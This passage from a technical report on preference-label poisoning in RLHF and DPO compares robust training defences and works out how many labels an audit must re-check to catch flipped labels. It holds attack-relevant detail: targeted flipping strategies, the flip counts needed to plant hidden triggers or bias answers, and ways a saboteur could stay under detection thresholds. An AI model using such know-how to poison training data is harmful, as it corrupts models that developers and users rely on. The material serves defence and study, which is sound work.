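The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from SHP, the dataset of Reddit votes, and flipped 48,000 of them. The paper presents this 30% rate as a severe stress test, not as an estimate of real tampering. An existing small language model supplied 384 features for each answer, and training set only one weight per feature. The experiment measured the divergence between each model and one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels, averaged over 5,000 new prompts with 100 candidate answers each.

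The top-impact attack flipped the 48,000 comparisons with the highest scores. The targeted attack was designed to move the model as far from its starting point as clean training would, but in the opposite direction. It selected flips one at a time so that their combined effect cancelled the effect of the honest labels. In the table, "with penalty" means that training included an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model. WDPO was designed for annotator preferences that vary between groups or change over time.

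| Training method | No flips, K set to 0 | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
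| Chowdhury and colleagues | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best against the top-impact attack, but that attack flips exactly the comparisons that Trim-K deletes, so an insider who knew about the defence would not use that attack. The remaining 0.018 is due to the discarded data, since Trim-K gave the same figure on a clean dataset when K was 48,000.

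The targeted attack is the more informative test, and Trim-K on its own did worse there than no defence. It deleted 48,000 comparisons, but only 20,232 of them were among the 48,000 with flipped labels. The other 27,768 had honest labels, so the share of false labels fell only from 30% to 25%. The penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding Trim-K reduced it by a further 9%, to 0.118, and adding soft trimming instead reduced it by a further 5%.

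Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO had the lowest divergence under random flips but the highest under the targeted attack, nearly four times that of ordinary DPO. WDPO was the most stable against targeted flips, but its divergence was almost as high with no flips. It also penalizes distance from the starting model, so it is probably stable because it learns less from all labels, including correct ones.

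### When the defence costs more than the attack

A smaller experiment varied the flip rate under the targeted attack, using 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. It measured divergence on only two candidate answers per prompt, so its figures are not comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Flipped | DPO | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
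| SHP | 10% | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 10% | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 10% | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty moved the model at least twice as far from the clean model as the attack did without a defence. At 10%, the two distances were about equal on SHP, but the defended model was still further from the clean one on the other datasets. The defence clearly helped only at 20% and above. The largest K in the worked example is 2.5% of the labels, half the lowest rate in this experiment. On this evidence, the defence would change the model more than any tampering within the tolerable number would.

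Divergence is an imperfect measure of harm, though, because it treats every departure from the clean model alike. A developer might accept a larger departure that keeps the model closer to its starting point in order to avoid a smaller one towards an attacker's goal. Divergence is also an average over all prompts, so a reassuring bound for the whole dataset gives little assurance about any one topic. In the worked example, 50 of the 1,000 product comparisons are flipped. If β is 1, no score can exceed 2, so these flips shift the average push of the whole dataset by at most 0.001, but they can shift the average push of the product comparisons by up to 0.1.

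The guarantee also covers only models with fixed features. When training can change the features, the effect of a flip depends on the state of the model, and the ranking by impact can change during training. In the paper's test on a very small neural network with 30% of labels flipped, the divergence was 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 with trimming added. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered it to 0.106. No theorem covers these results, and nobody has shown that they carry over to a full language model.

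### How the guaranteed error grows

Other theoretical work bounds how much worse the trained model's answers are than those of the best model. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) allow an attacker to inspect the dataset and alter any share ε of the comparisons, including both answers and labels. Their method fits a reward model, sets aside the share ε of labels that the model rates least probable, refits the model without them, and repeats. It then trains the main model assuming the least favourable reward function consistent with the data.

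Setting aside improbable labels is nearly the reverse of trimming by impact, which does not depend on the label's content. Where honest people often disagree, many of the labels set aside as improbable will be honest minority views.

How fast the guaranteed loss grows with ε depends on coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the answers that matter.

| What the data must cover | Loss grows roughly with | To halve the loss, ε must fall to |
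|---|---|---|
| Every direction in which answers can differ | ε | One half |
| Only the directions that matter for the best model | ε^(1/4) | One sixteenth |
| The same, plus a condition on the best model's average features | √ε | One quarter |

These bounds describe how the loss grows, but they are far too loose to predict its actual size. The last bound also contains the number of features to the power of 1.5, which is about 7,500 for the 384 features in the SHP experiment. Mandal and colleagues tested their methods only in a simulated grid world.

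Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, reported gaps in the proofs of an earlier version of the paper discussed above; the growth rates given here come from its July 2026 revision. Their own analysis covers both RLHF and DPO, again with fixed features, and lets an adversary read the dataset before changing any labels it chooses, up to a given share. When labels are flipped at random, their error bound halves if the dataset grows fourfold, as it does with clean data. More data does not help in the same way when an adversary chooses which labels to flip and can flip a fixed share of them. In the bounds of Mandal and colleagues, one part of the loss shrinks as the dataset grows, but the part due to corruption depends only on the share corrupted.

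The same analysis shows that when developers randomly reverse some labels to protect annotators' privacy, tampering after this step is harder to withstand than tampering before it. Training has to amplify the labels to compensate for the privacy noise, which also amplifies any later flips. An insider on the data team would therefore have an advantage over an annotator.

*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantees beyond fixed features by replacing the usual logarithmic penalty with a squared one. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and is 6.9 when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.1%. The squared penalty never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of any single false label. The guarantee assumes that attackers control a random subset of the labels, but can set those labels however they like.

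That assumption poorly describes a vendor's employee with access to all 100,000 labels, but it comes close to describing a dishonest annotator who receives work at random, because the annotator can choose how to label each comparison but not which comparisons to receive. Random assignment therefore gives the developer a stronger mathematical guarantee.

### The limit that an audit has to supply

Trim-K needs a value for K before training starts, and the method of Mandal and colleagues needs the share of the data that is corrupted. Online RLHF, where people judge new answers while the model is still learning, has a similar limitation. The defence in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, is guaranteed only if the attacker's number of manipulations stays within a known budget.

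The guarantee no longer applies if the true number of flips exceeds K, but setting K too high makes the developer throw away good comparisons. With K set to 48,000 on the clean SHP dataset, where no labels had been flipped, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. The discarded comparisons are also high-impact ones. When both methods included the penalty, deleting such comparisons from clean data moved the model further than deleting the same number at random.

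A developer cannot find K by trying several values and keeping the best model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* tested this on datasets with 20% of labels flipped, choosing the K that brought each model closest to a model trained on clean labels, which a real developer would not have. Only 15 of the 36 chosen values were at or above the true 20%. For Trim-K without the penalty, the chosen K was usually zero, because trimming made the model worse.

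The limit has to come from checking labels. An audit of a random sample can show, with a stated confidence, that the dataset contains no more than a certain number of false labels ("How many labels to check when the check is reliable"). If the audit supports a limit of 2,500 with 95% confidence, the developer can set K to 2,500, and the training guarantee holds with the same confidence. The guarantee covers only flipped labels, so the developer also needs evidence that nobody added or rewrote comparisons.

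The bound determines how low the limit has to be. When K is a small part of the dataset, halving K roughly halves the Trim-K bound on the shift and cuts the bound on divergence to a quarter, provided the curvature stays about the same. Under Mandal and colleagues' weakest coverage condition, halving the guaranteed loss requires lowering the limit to a sixteenth, and the audit would need about sixteen times as many re-checks.

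In the worked example, ordinary training works better, combined with an audit that brings the limit down to the tolerable number. Trimming with a penalty is worth considering if the audit cannot rule out tampering with 10% or 20% of the labels, perhaps because honest disagreement obscures the result. The impact score is useful in either case. Instead of deleting the 2,500 highest-impact comparisons, the developer can have them re-checked and keep those that pass, which avoids most of the harm of discarding clean data ("Deciding which labels to sample").

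## How many labels to check when the check is reliable

In the simplest audit, the auditor draws labels at random, has each one re-checked and looks for flips. The number of labels to draw depends on how much tampering the developer wants to detect and how sure it wants to be of detecting it. To keep the arithmetic simple, this section assumes that a re-check catches every flipped label and never flags an honest one. Real re-checks are much less reliable because honest people disagree (see "How many labels to check when honest people disagree"), so the figures below are minimums for a random sample.

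Financial auditors call this method discovery sampling. According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, the aim is to learn whether the records contain even one case of a problem that the auditor expects to be rare, such as fraud.

### The chance of missing every flip

If a share f of the labels is false, a label drawn at random is honest with probability 1 − f. The audit misses the tampering only if all n labels in the sample are honest, which happens with probability:

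(1 − f)^n

With 1% of the labels false, a sample of 100 misses every flip 37% of the time, and a sample of 299 misses them all just under 5% of the time. The detection confidence, c, is the chance of finding at least one flip, or 1 − (1 − f)^n. Solving for n gives the sample size, rounded up to a whole number:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f)

| Share of labels flipped | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
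|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When f is small, the sample sizes in the 95% column are about 3/f, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − f) is close to −f. A sample of this size contains about three flips on average. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, gives 4.6 as the corresponding number for 99%.

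This formula does not include the size of the dataset. Rivest compares the problem to finding a black grain in well-mixed sand. If a fixed share of the grains is black, a handful is equally likely to contain a black grain whether it comes from a cup or a beach.

Which labels the insider flips makes no difference either, as long as the auditor draws labels at random and the insider cannot foresee which ones will be checked. In the worked example, 1,000 flips are as easy to find when two annotators produced all of them as when 200 annotators produced five each.

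Any confidence level for detecting tampering assumes a particular rate of tampering. Checking a sample of 299 labels gives a 95% chance of finding a flipped label if 1% of all labels are flipped, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% are.

It also covers only sampling risk. The US standard for audit sampling, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, defines this as the possibility that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than a test of every item would. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, defines non-sampling risk as the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason. This includes a financial auditor accepting a forged invoice in the sample as genuine, or a re-checker agreeing with a flipped label. Discovery sampling and the formula above both assume that such mistakes never happen.

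### When the target is a number of flips

The tolerable number K is a count, so the auditor often needs the sample size for D flips among N labels. The formula above also allows the auditor to draw the same label twice, which nobody would do in practice. If all n labels in the sample are different, the exact chance of missing every flip is:

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

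Each factor is the chance that the next label is honest, given that all the earlier ones were. This is the hypergeometric calculation, and a computer can try successive values of n until the product falls below 5%.

A shortcut comes from looking at the flips instead of the sample. Any one flip has a chance of about 1 − n/N of staying outside the sample, so all D of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Solving for n gives:

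n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/D))

Nuclear inspectors use this formula when they check whether countries have diverted nuclear material to weapons. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the inspection agency, the IAEA (2022), sets D to the smallest number of items a diverter would have to tamper with to obtain the amount of concern. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017) works through the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. The amount of concern for this kind of fuel is 75 kg, so a diverter would need 15 assemblies. Inspectors check five assemblies to have a 50% chance of catching the diversion.

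The IAEA's assumption about the adversary suits label audits well. A diverter who wants to avoid detection takes no more than the plan requires, and a careful saboteur flips no more labels than it takes to change the model. In a label audit, D is the tolerable number. (Strictly, the audit only has to catch K + 1 flips, but planning for K costs almost nothing extra.)

Election auditors reached nearly the same formula. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, replace N with N − (D − 1)/2. They prove that the resulting number of checks is never too small, and is at most three too large for any confidence up to 99.75%. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the IAEA's version of the formula gives at most three more checks than the exact calculation in all cases that matter to nuclear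 inspectors.

For 50 flips among 100,000 labels, the IAEA's formula gives 5,816 checks at 95% confidence, and the exact calculation gives 5,815. The table uses the exact calculation for the worked example, including the three values of K from "How many tampered labels it takes to change a model".

| Flips to detect | Labels in the pool | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (K for general degradation) | 100,000 | 119 | 182 |
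| 250 | 100,000 | 1,190 | 1,823 |
| 100 (K for a hidden trigger) | 100,000 | 2,950 | 4,499 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 5,815 | 8,797 |
| 25 (K for product recommendations) | 1,000 on that topic | 112 | 167 |

Ruling out general degradation takes few checks because an insider has to flip so many labels to cause it. Product recommendations also take few checks, because the auditor samples that topic separately. Finding the same 25 flips in a sample of the whole dataset would take about 11,300 checks ("Deciding which labels to sample").

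If the number of flips needed to cause harm stays the same as the dataset grows, the auditor has to check a fixed share of the labels. To catch at least one of 250 flips with 95% confidence, that share is 1 − 0.05^(1/250), or about 1.2%, which is 1,190 checks for 100,000 labels and about 119,000 for ten million. If causing harm instead required flipping a fixed 0.25% of the labels, about 1,200 checks would be enough for either dataset.

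California required election officials to audit 1% of precincts. Aslam and colleagues object that a flat rate like this is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. By the rule of three, a 1% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one bad item only if there are at least 300 of them. In the worked example, a 1% sample is 1,000 labels. It would almost certainly include at least one flipped label if there were 2,500, but would have only about a 40% chance of doing so if there were 50.

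### What a clean sample supports

If an auditor checks n labels and finds no flips, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the flipped share, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet seen a certain complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. Finding no flips in 300 labels gives a limit of 1%, and finding none in 3,000 gives a limit of 0.1%.

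The limit reaches zero only when the auditor has checked every label. Likewise, according to guidance from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), sampling a shipment of plants can show with known confidence that infestation is below a certain level, but it can never prove that a pest is absent.

The 95% means that if the flipped share were above the limit, fewer than 5% of samples of that size would contain no flips. It is not the probability that this dataset is clean, which also depends on how likely tampering was before the audit.

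A simple prior (a statement of what the developer believed beforehand) shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that either nobody tampered with the data or an insider flipped exactly 1% of the labels, and that the developer considered the two equally likely. A sample of 299 comes out clean every time in the first case and 4.95% of the time in the second. After a clean result, the probability of tampering is:

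(0.5 × 0.0495) / (0.5 × 0.0495 + 0.5 × 1) = 4.7%

With other priors, or an insider who flipped only 0.05% of the labels, the same clean sample leaves very different probabilities.

| Probability of tampering before the audit | After 299 clean checks, if the insider flipped 1% | After 299 clean checks, if the insider flipped 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 46% |
| 90% | 31% | 89% |

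A clean sample should therefore reassure a developer less if they have good reason to suspect an insider. In either case, 299 checks provide almost no evidence about whether an insider flipped 50 labels.

*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) states that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level "with a chance of β". This is wrong, because the paper defines β as the chance that a bad batch passes, which cannot be converted into a probability about an accepted batch without a prior.

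Developers who want a probability for their own dataset have to choose a prior, and the choice matters most when the sample is clean. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. If doctors start from the known risk of the old agent, 0.15%, and think it unlikely that the new one is more than five times as dangerous, the limit falls to 0.11%. Different priors that were meant to be uninformative also gave different results.

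The same paper warns against using the upper limit as an estimate in later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for certain metabolic disorders in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Setting the test's false-positive rate at its upper limit, 3/13,000, gave a 1.8% chance that she had a disorder. This supposedly cautious figure made illness look less likely than a false-positive rate that combined the data with expert opinion, which gave a 5.3% chance. Similarly, a developer judging an accused annotator will underestimate how suspicious a wrong label is if it assumes that honest people record the wrong choice by accident as often as the upper limit allows.

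### When the re-check misses some flips

Suppose now that a re-check recognizes only a share s of the flips it examines but still never accuses an honest label. The audit finds a flip only if the auditor draws it and the re-checker recognizes it, so each check succeeds with probability s × f instead of f:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − s × f)

The IAEA separates the same two steps, which it calls selection and identification, and combines their probabilities into the probability of detection. At 95% confidence and with 1% of labels false, the auditor needs 299 checks if s is 100%, 373 if it is 80% and 598 if it is 50%. For a fixed number of flips, dividing the earlier sample size by s is accurate enough and gives slightly more checks than needed. Finding at least one of 50 flips among 100,000 labels with an 80% re-check takes about 7,300 checks. If the sample is clean, the upper limit on the share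 of false labels rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n).

The right value of s is the share of a saboteur's flips that a re-check would catch, and those flips are likely to be on close calls. If a re-check catches only 10% of them, the auditor needs 2,995 checks to detect tampering that affects 1% of the labels. One way to estimate s is to secretly reverse some trusted labels, including some on close calls, and count how many the re-checkers catch.

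Nuclear inspectors use several kinds of measurement to detect hard-to-spot tampering. A quick test shows whether a container holds any nuclear material, a second detects whether a large part is missing, and a laboratory analysis can reveal the loss of a small fraction. In Geist's example of a plant with 200 items and a target of 50%, the inspectors' software assigns six measurements of the first kind, three of the second and one of the third. A label audit could divide its budget similarly, with one re-checker for most labels and a slower panel for some of the close calls.

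A second re-check helps only if the second person can catch what the first one missed. If two re-checkers each independently recognize half of the flips, together they recognize 75%. The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which shrink when inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic errors, which do not. Altered labelling instructions cause a systematic error, so adding re-checkers who follow those instructions does not help.

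### Stopping at the first hit or allowing a few

All the sample sizes so far assume that the dataset passes only if the auditor finds no flips. This rule keeps the sample as small as possible, but a failed audit doesn't show that the tampering exceeded K. With 5,815 checks, a dataset of 100,000 labels with ten flips would fail 45% of the time, even if the developer would tolerate 50. Aslam and colleagues call the test one-sided because a clean sample rules out the stated amount of fraud with high confidence, while finding a bad item is only a reason to investigate more widely.

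Manufacturers often use a more forgiving rule, called acceptance sampling. The inspector accepts a batch if the number of defects in the sample is no higher than a set limit, called the acceptance number. The US military first used this rule to judge deliveries of equipment, and Klie and colleagues adapted it to batches of annotated data. The plan has to limit both consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a batch with an unacceptable error rate, and producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a batch with an acceptable one. The online textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 10% for consumer's risk and 5% for producer's risk as common choices.

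To find a plan, Klie and colleagues start with an acceptance number of zero and raise it until a single sample size satisfies both limits. Suppose a developer wants to reject a dataset with 1% wrong labels at least 95% of the time, and to accept one with 0.1% at least 95% of the time, since annotators sometimes click the wrong button. For a very large dataset, the search goes as follows:

| Wrong labels allowed in the sample | Checks needed | Chance of accepting 1% wrong | Chance of rejecting 0.1% wrong |
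|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 3% |

The third plan is the first to meet both limits. It takes about twice as many checks, but cuts false alarms from one in four to about one in forty. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces a table that financial auditors use from an accounting guide, also shows the drawback of tolerating errors. After 300 checks, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.0% if the auditor found no errors, 1.6% if they found one and 2.1% if they found two.

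Acceptance sampling and label audits both assume a fixed batch, a random sample and an inspector who can tell good items from bad. But a factory's defects are usually accidents, so one more or less means little, whereas a deliberately flipped label shows that somebody is sabotaging the data. If the re-check could tell deliberate flips from innocent mistakes, the developer should fail the dataset on finding the first flip, even if K made the problem look small. Manufacturers have moved in this direction for their own reasons. SAE's *Zero Acceptance Number Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* states that conventional plans that allow some defects are "no longer desirable".

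With an ordinary re-check, the same rule would fail almost every preference dataset, even without a saboteur. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) judged 14.9% of 1,490 randomly chosen HH-RLHF records to be faulty, so an auditor would find the first faulty record after about seven checks.

Auditors can fail the dataset at the first flipped label and still check the rest of the sample, which may show whether the flips share an annotator or a topic. The IAEA draws up a separate follow-up sample once inspectors have found a defect.

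Election officials in some US states go further by using risk-limiting audits. They check a sample of ballots and move to a full hand count unless the sample gives strong evidence that the reported outcome is right (*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, 2009). *SOBA* (2011) defines the risk limit as the maximum chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome, so an audit with a 5% risk limit has at least a 95% chance of correcting one.

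These audits start by assuming that the reported winner did not win, and they drop that assumption only if the evidence contradicts it. Label audits for sabotage should likewise start by assuming that more than K labels were flipped. In an election, the margin of victory helps to set the equivalent of K. In an example from Aslam and colleagues, a candidate wins by 1% in a county with 400 precincts, and a cheat would not dare to change more than 20% of the votes in any precinct. To have changed the outcome, the cheat must have corrupted at least ten precincts. Auditors would need to check 103 precincts to find at least one of those with 95% confidence.

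A preference dataset also has no equivalent of a full hand count of paper ballots, which election officials treat as correct by definition. A developer could re-check all 100,000 labels, but the result would be only as accurate as the re-checkers. For most developers, re-checking every label from the affected topic or annotator is a more realistic last step.

An auditor who dislikes a result must not keep sampling until it improves. Suppose the auditor plans 299 checks and finds one wrong label, then extends the sample to 473 because the table above allows one wrong label at that size. If 1% of the labels are wrong, allowing this extension raises the chance of accepting the dataset from 5% to 7.6%. Allowing a further extension to 628, with two wrong labels permitted, raises it to 9.3%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which uses the same kind of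 sampling to limit how many relevant items a search has missed, requires the auditor to fix the rule before seeing any results.

With newer methods, the auditor can look at the estimate after every check and stop at any time. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever et al., 2026) tested one such method on 33,403 labels of wildlife records from Kenya. The method predicts where corrections are likely, checks more labels there and adjusts the estimate for the uneven sampling. Its guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor. To estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence, it needed a median of 603 expert reviews. An earlier method that also allowed stopping at any time needed 4,021, and a standard bound for a fixed sample needed 4,154.

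A margin of two percentage points is too wide for a developer looking for sabotage. In the worked example, it amounts to 2,000 labels, which is 40 times the 50 flips that could noticeably bias product recommendations. The method also treats the expert's answer as the truth, which is more reasonable when the expert is identifying an animal's species than when the expert is choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

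## How many labels to check when honest people disagree

The sample sizes in the previous section apply only if a re-check never flags an honest label. With preference data, a re-checker often honestly prefers the other answer, so auditors have to test whether mismatches are more common than honest disagreement can explain.

### How often people agree

Expert judges agree on roughly 70% to 80% of comparisons. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced them. They agreed 71% of the time, even though an average comparison took over an hour. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 comparisons. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed 57.8% of the time. Agreement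 was higher in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where a second expert with a similar research background judged 400 comparisons of answers to scientific questions and matched the first on 82%. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement for 300 ordinary prompts. The worked example uses 75%, the middle of this range.

Annotators do not agree much more even when researchers create a quality difference on purpose. *JudgmentBench* (2026) did this, and annotators chose the better output only 66.9% of the time.

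Papers often report Cohen's or Fleiss's kappa instead of a percentage. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With two choices that are equally common overall, it equals 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate. The rubric paper's 71.4% agreement rate gives 0.428, the same kappa it reports. Its kappa ranges from 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts, or agreement rates of about 75% and 67%.

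Some published agreement figures are much higher because the developers removed disagreement before measuring it. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five ratings per answer, kept the three that agreed most and dropped annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, and about half of all annotations were removed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a similar filter and also removed comparisons on which the three remaining annotators were far apart. It reports a kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalize large disagreements more than small ones. An auditor who took such a figure as the honest agreement rate for unfiltered data would mistake ordinary disagreement for tampering. There are few other published figures to use, since according to Lambert the HelpSteer series contains the largest human preference datasets released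 in recent years.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restored the discarded HelpSteer2 annotations to study why people disagree. Annotators preferred opposite answers on 24% of the comparisons in HelpSteer2 and 39% in a second dataset, MultiPref. These figures leave out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers examined samples of the disagreements by hand. Answer length played a part in 44% of them in HelpSteer2 and 38% in MultiPref, while factual or other errors played a part in 24% and 14%. The RLHFPoison experiment also manipulated length, by flipping 5% of labels, so a saboteur with the same aim could pass off flipped labels as the most common kind of honest disagreement.

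### Testing for a fall in the agreement rate

A single mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. Suppose 1% of the labels in the worked example are flipped. In 1,000 re-checks, the auditor can expect about 247 mismatches on honest labels and seven or eight on flipped ones, so only about 3% of the mismatches come from tampering. The total of 255 is also hard to distinguish from the 250 expected in an honest dataset, because chance typically moves the count by about 14.

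The auditor can still look for a fall in the agreement rate. An honest label matches the re-check with probability a, and a flipped label with probability 1 − a. If an insider flips a random share f of the labels, the agreement rate is:

(1 − f) × a + f × (1 − a) = a − f(2a − 1)

Flipping 1% of the labels lowers the agreement rate by 0.5 percentage points when a is 75% and by 0.94 points when a is 97%.

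The test fails the dataset if the agreement rate in the sample is below a threshold somewhere between a and the tampered rate, which is called b below. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the tampering, the usual approximation for the sample size is:

n = [1.645 × (√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]²

The gap a − b shrinks in proportion to f, the share of flipped labels, but random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of re-checks. Halving f therefore roughly quadruples the number of re-checks needed, whereas it would only double that number if re-checks were perfect.

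| Share of labels flipped | Perfect re-check | Honest agreement of 97% | Honest agreement of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 250 | 3,350 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 770 | 13,200 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,080 | 81,700 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 15,300 | 325,700 |

(The figure of 250 comes from exact binomial probabilities, because the approximation is too optimistic for small samples with few mismatches.)

In the worked example, where the tolerable number K is 2,500 labels, ruling out general degradation takes 13,200 re-checks instead of 119. At 1.92 minutes per comparison, the median time that *JudgmentBench* recorded, this is about 420 hours of work, which a developer could manage. At more than an hour per comparison, as in *GDPval*, it would take over 13,000 hours.

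An auditor can't reliably detect smaller amounts of tampering. With 500 flips among the 100,000 labels, even re-checking every label would detect the fall in agreement only about 57% of the time. Sampling a topic separately helps less than it did with a perfect re-check. If honest agreement on the 1,000 product recommendations is also 75%, an auditor who re-checked all of them would have a 95% chance of noticing only if there were at least about 93 flips. But 50 flips are enough to cut the neutral answer's lead by a fifth, and K for that topic is 25.

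A passing result also sets an upper limit on the share of labels that were tampered with. At 95% confidence, the limit is (a − observed match rate + 1.645 standard errors) / (2a − 1). If a is 75% and exactly 75% of 3,350 re-checked labels match, the limit is about 2.5%.

All these figures assume that the auditor knows a, and an error in a affects the test in the same way as tampering. If the true honest rate is 74.5% and the auditor believes it is 75%, an untouched dataset looks as though an insider had flipped 1% of its labels. Estimating a to within half a point, with 95% confidence, takes about 28,800 pairs of judgements that the developer knows to be honest. The comparisons must also resemble the ones under audit, because the rate varies so much between topics. Past audits of the same vendor's work are a risky source for a, because any tampering at the time would be included in the baseline.

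The formula also assumes that the flips are spread randomly across comparisons. On a comparison where two honest people agree only 55% of the time, a flip lowers the chance of a match by 10 points instead of 50. If all the flips fall on such comparisons, the overall agreement rate drops only a fifth as much, and the auditor needs about 25 times as many re-checks.

### Testing one annotator at a time

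A saboteur who controls only their own labels is easier to find if the auditor calculates a separate agreement rate for each annotator. In the worked example, an annotator who flips all 500 of their labels lowers the whole dataset's rate by only 0.25 percentage points, but their own rate falls from 75% to 25%.

If an auditor tests 200 people and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about ten honest annotators will fail. To keep the chance of accusing even one honest annotator at 5%, the auditor can divide 5% by 200 and allow each test a false-alarm rate of 0.025%. The table uses this method, called the Bonferroni correction, and requires a 95% chance of catching the saboteur.

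| Labels flipped out of 500 | Agreement rate | Re-checks needed | Chance of detection if the auditor re-checks all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 250 | 50% | About 100 | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 65% | About 545 | 91% |
| 50 | 70% | About 2,100 | 15% |

An annotator given 25 re-checks fails if ten or fewer match. By an exact binomial calculation, an honest annotator has a 0.021% chance of failing, and someone who flips every label has a 97% chance. Testing every annotator takes 5,000 re-checks, or about 160 hours at the *JudgmentBench* pace. The test would expose the contractor who told 404 Media about choosing the worst answer on purpose, if that person had done so throughout.

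Detecting an annotator who flips a fifth of their 500 labels takes more re-checks than there are labels: 525 by the usual approximation, or about 545 using exact probabilities. A saboteur who flips only a tenth is fairly safe from detection. Ten such annotators would contribute 500 false labels in total, which is how many it might take to plant a hidden trigger if success depends on the share of the data that is false.

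The calculation uses one agreement rate for all honest annotators, but their rates surely differ. Someone who consistently prefers shorter answers than the re-checkers do might match them 65% of the time without flipping any labels, and the test cannot distinguish that person from someone who flips a fifth of their labels. A low agreement rate is a reason to look more closely at an annotator's work, but it does not justify an accusation.

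Developers have used agreement rates to screen annotators since the early days of RLHF. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT project in 2022 applied a "soft" rejection to annotators who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In the worked example, honest annotators average 75% agreement, so using that threshold to test for sabotage would fail about half of them.

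The fullest analysis of such tests is by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They were looking for carelessness. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. An expert labels a sample of the same comparisons, and each label matches the expert's with probability:

(1 + c × η) / 2

Here c measures how strongly the honest preferences of the annotator and the expert agree, on average across the comparisons. A fully careful annotator has an η of 1, so c equals 2a − 1, or 0.5 in the worked example. The paper proves that if c is known, no test that uses only matches and mismatches can do better than setting a threshold on the agreement rate.

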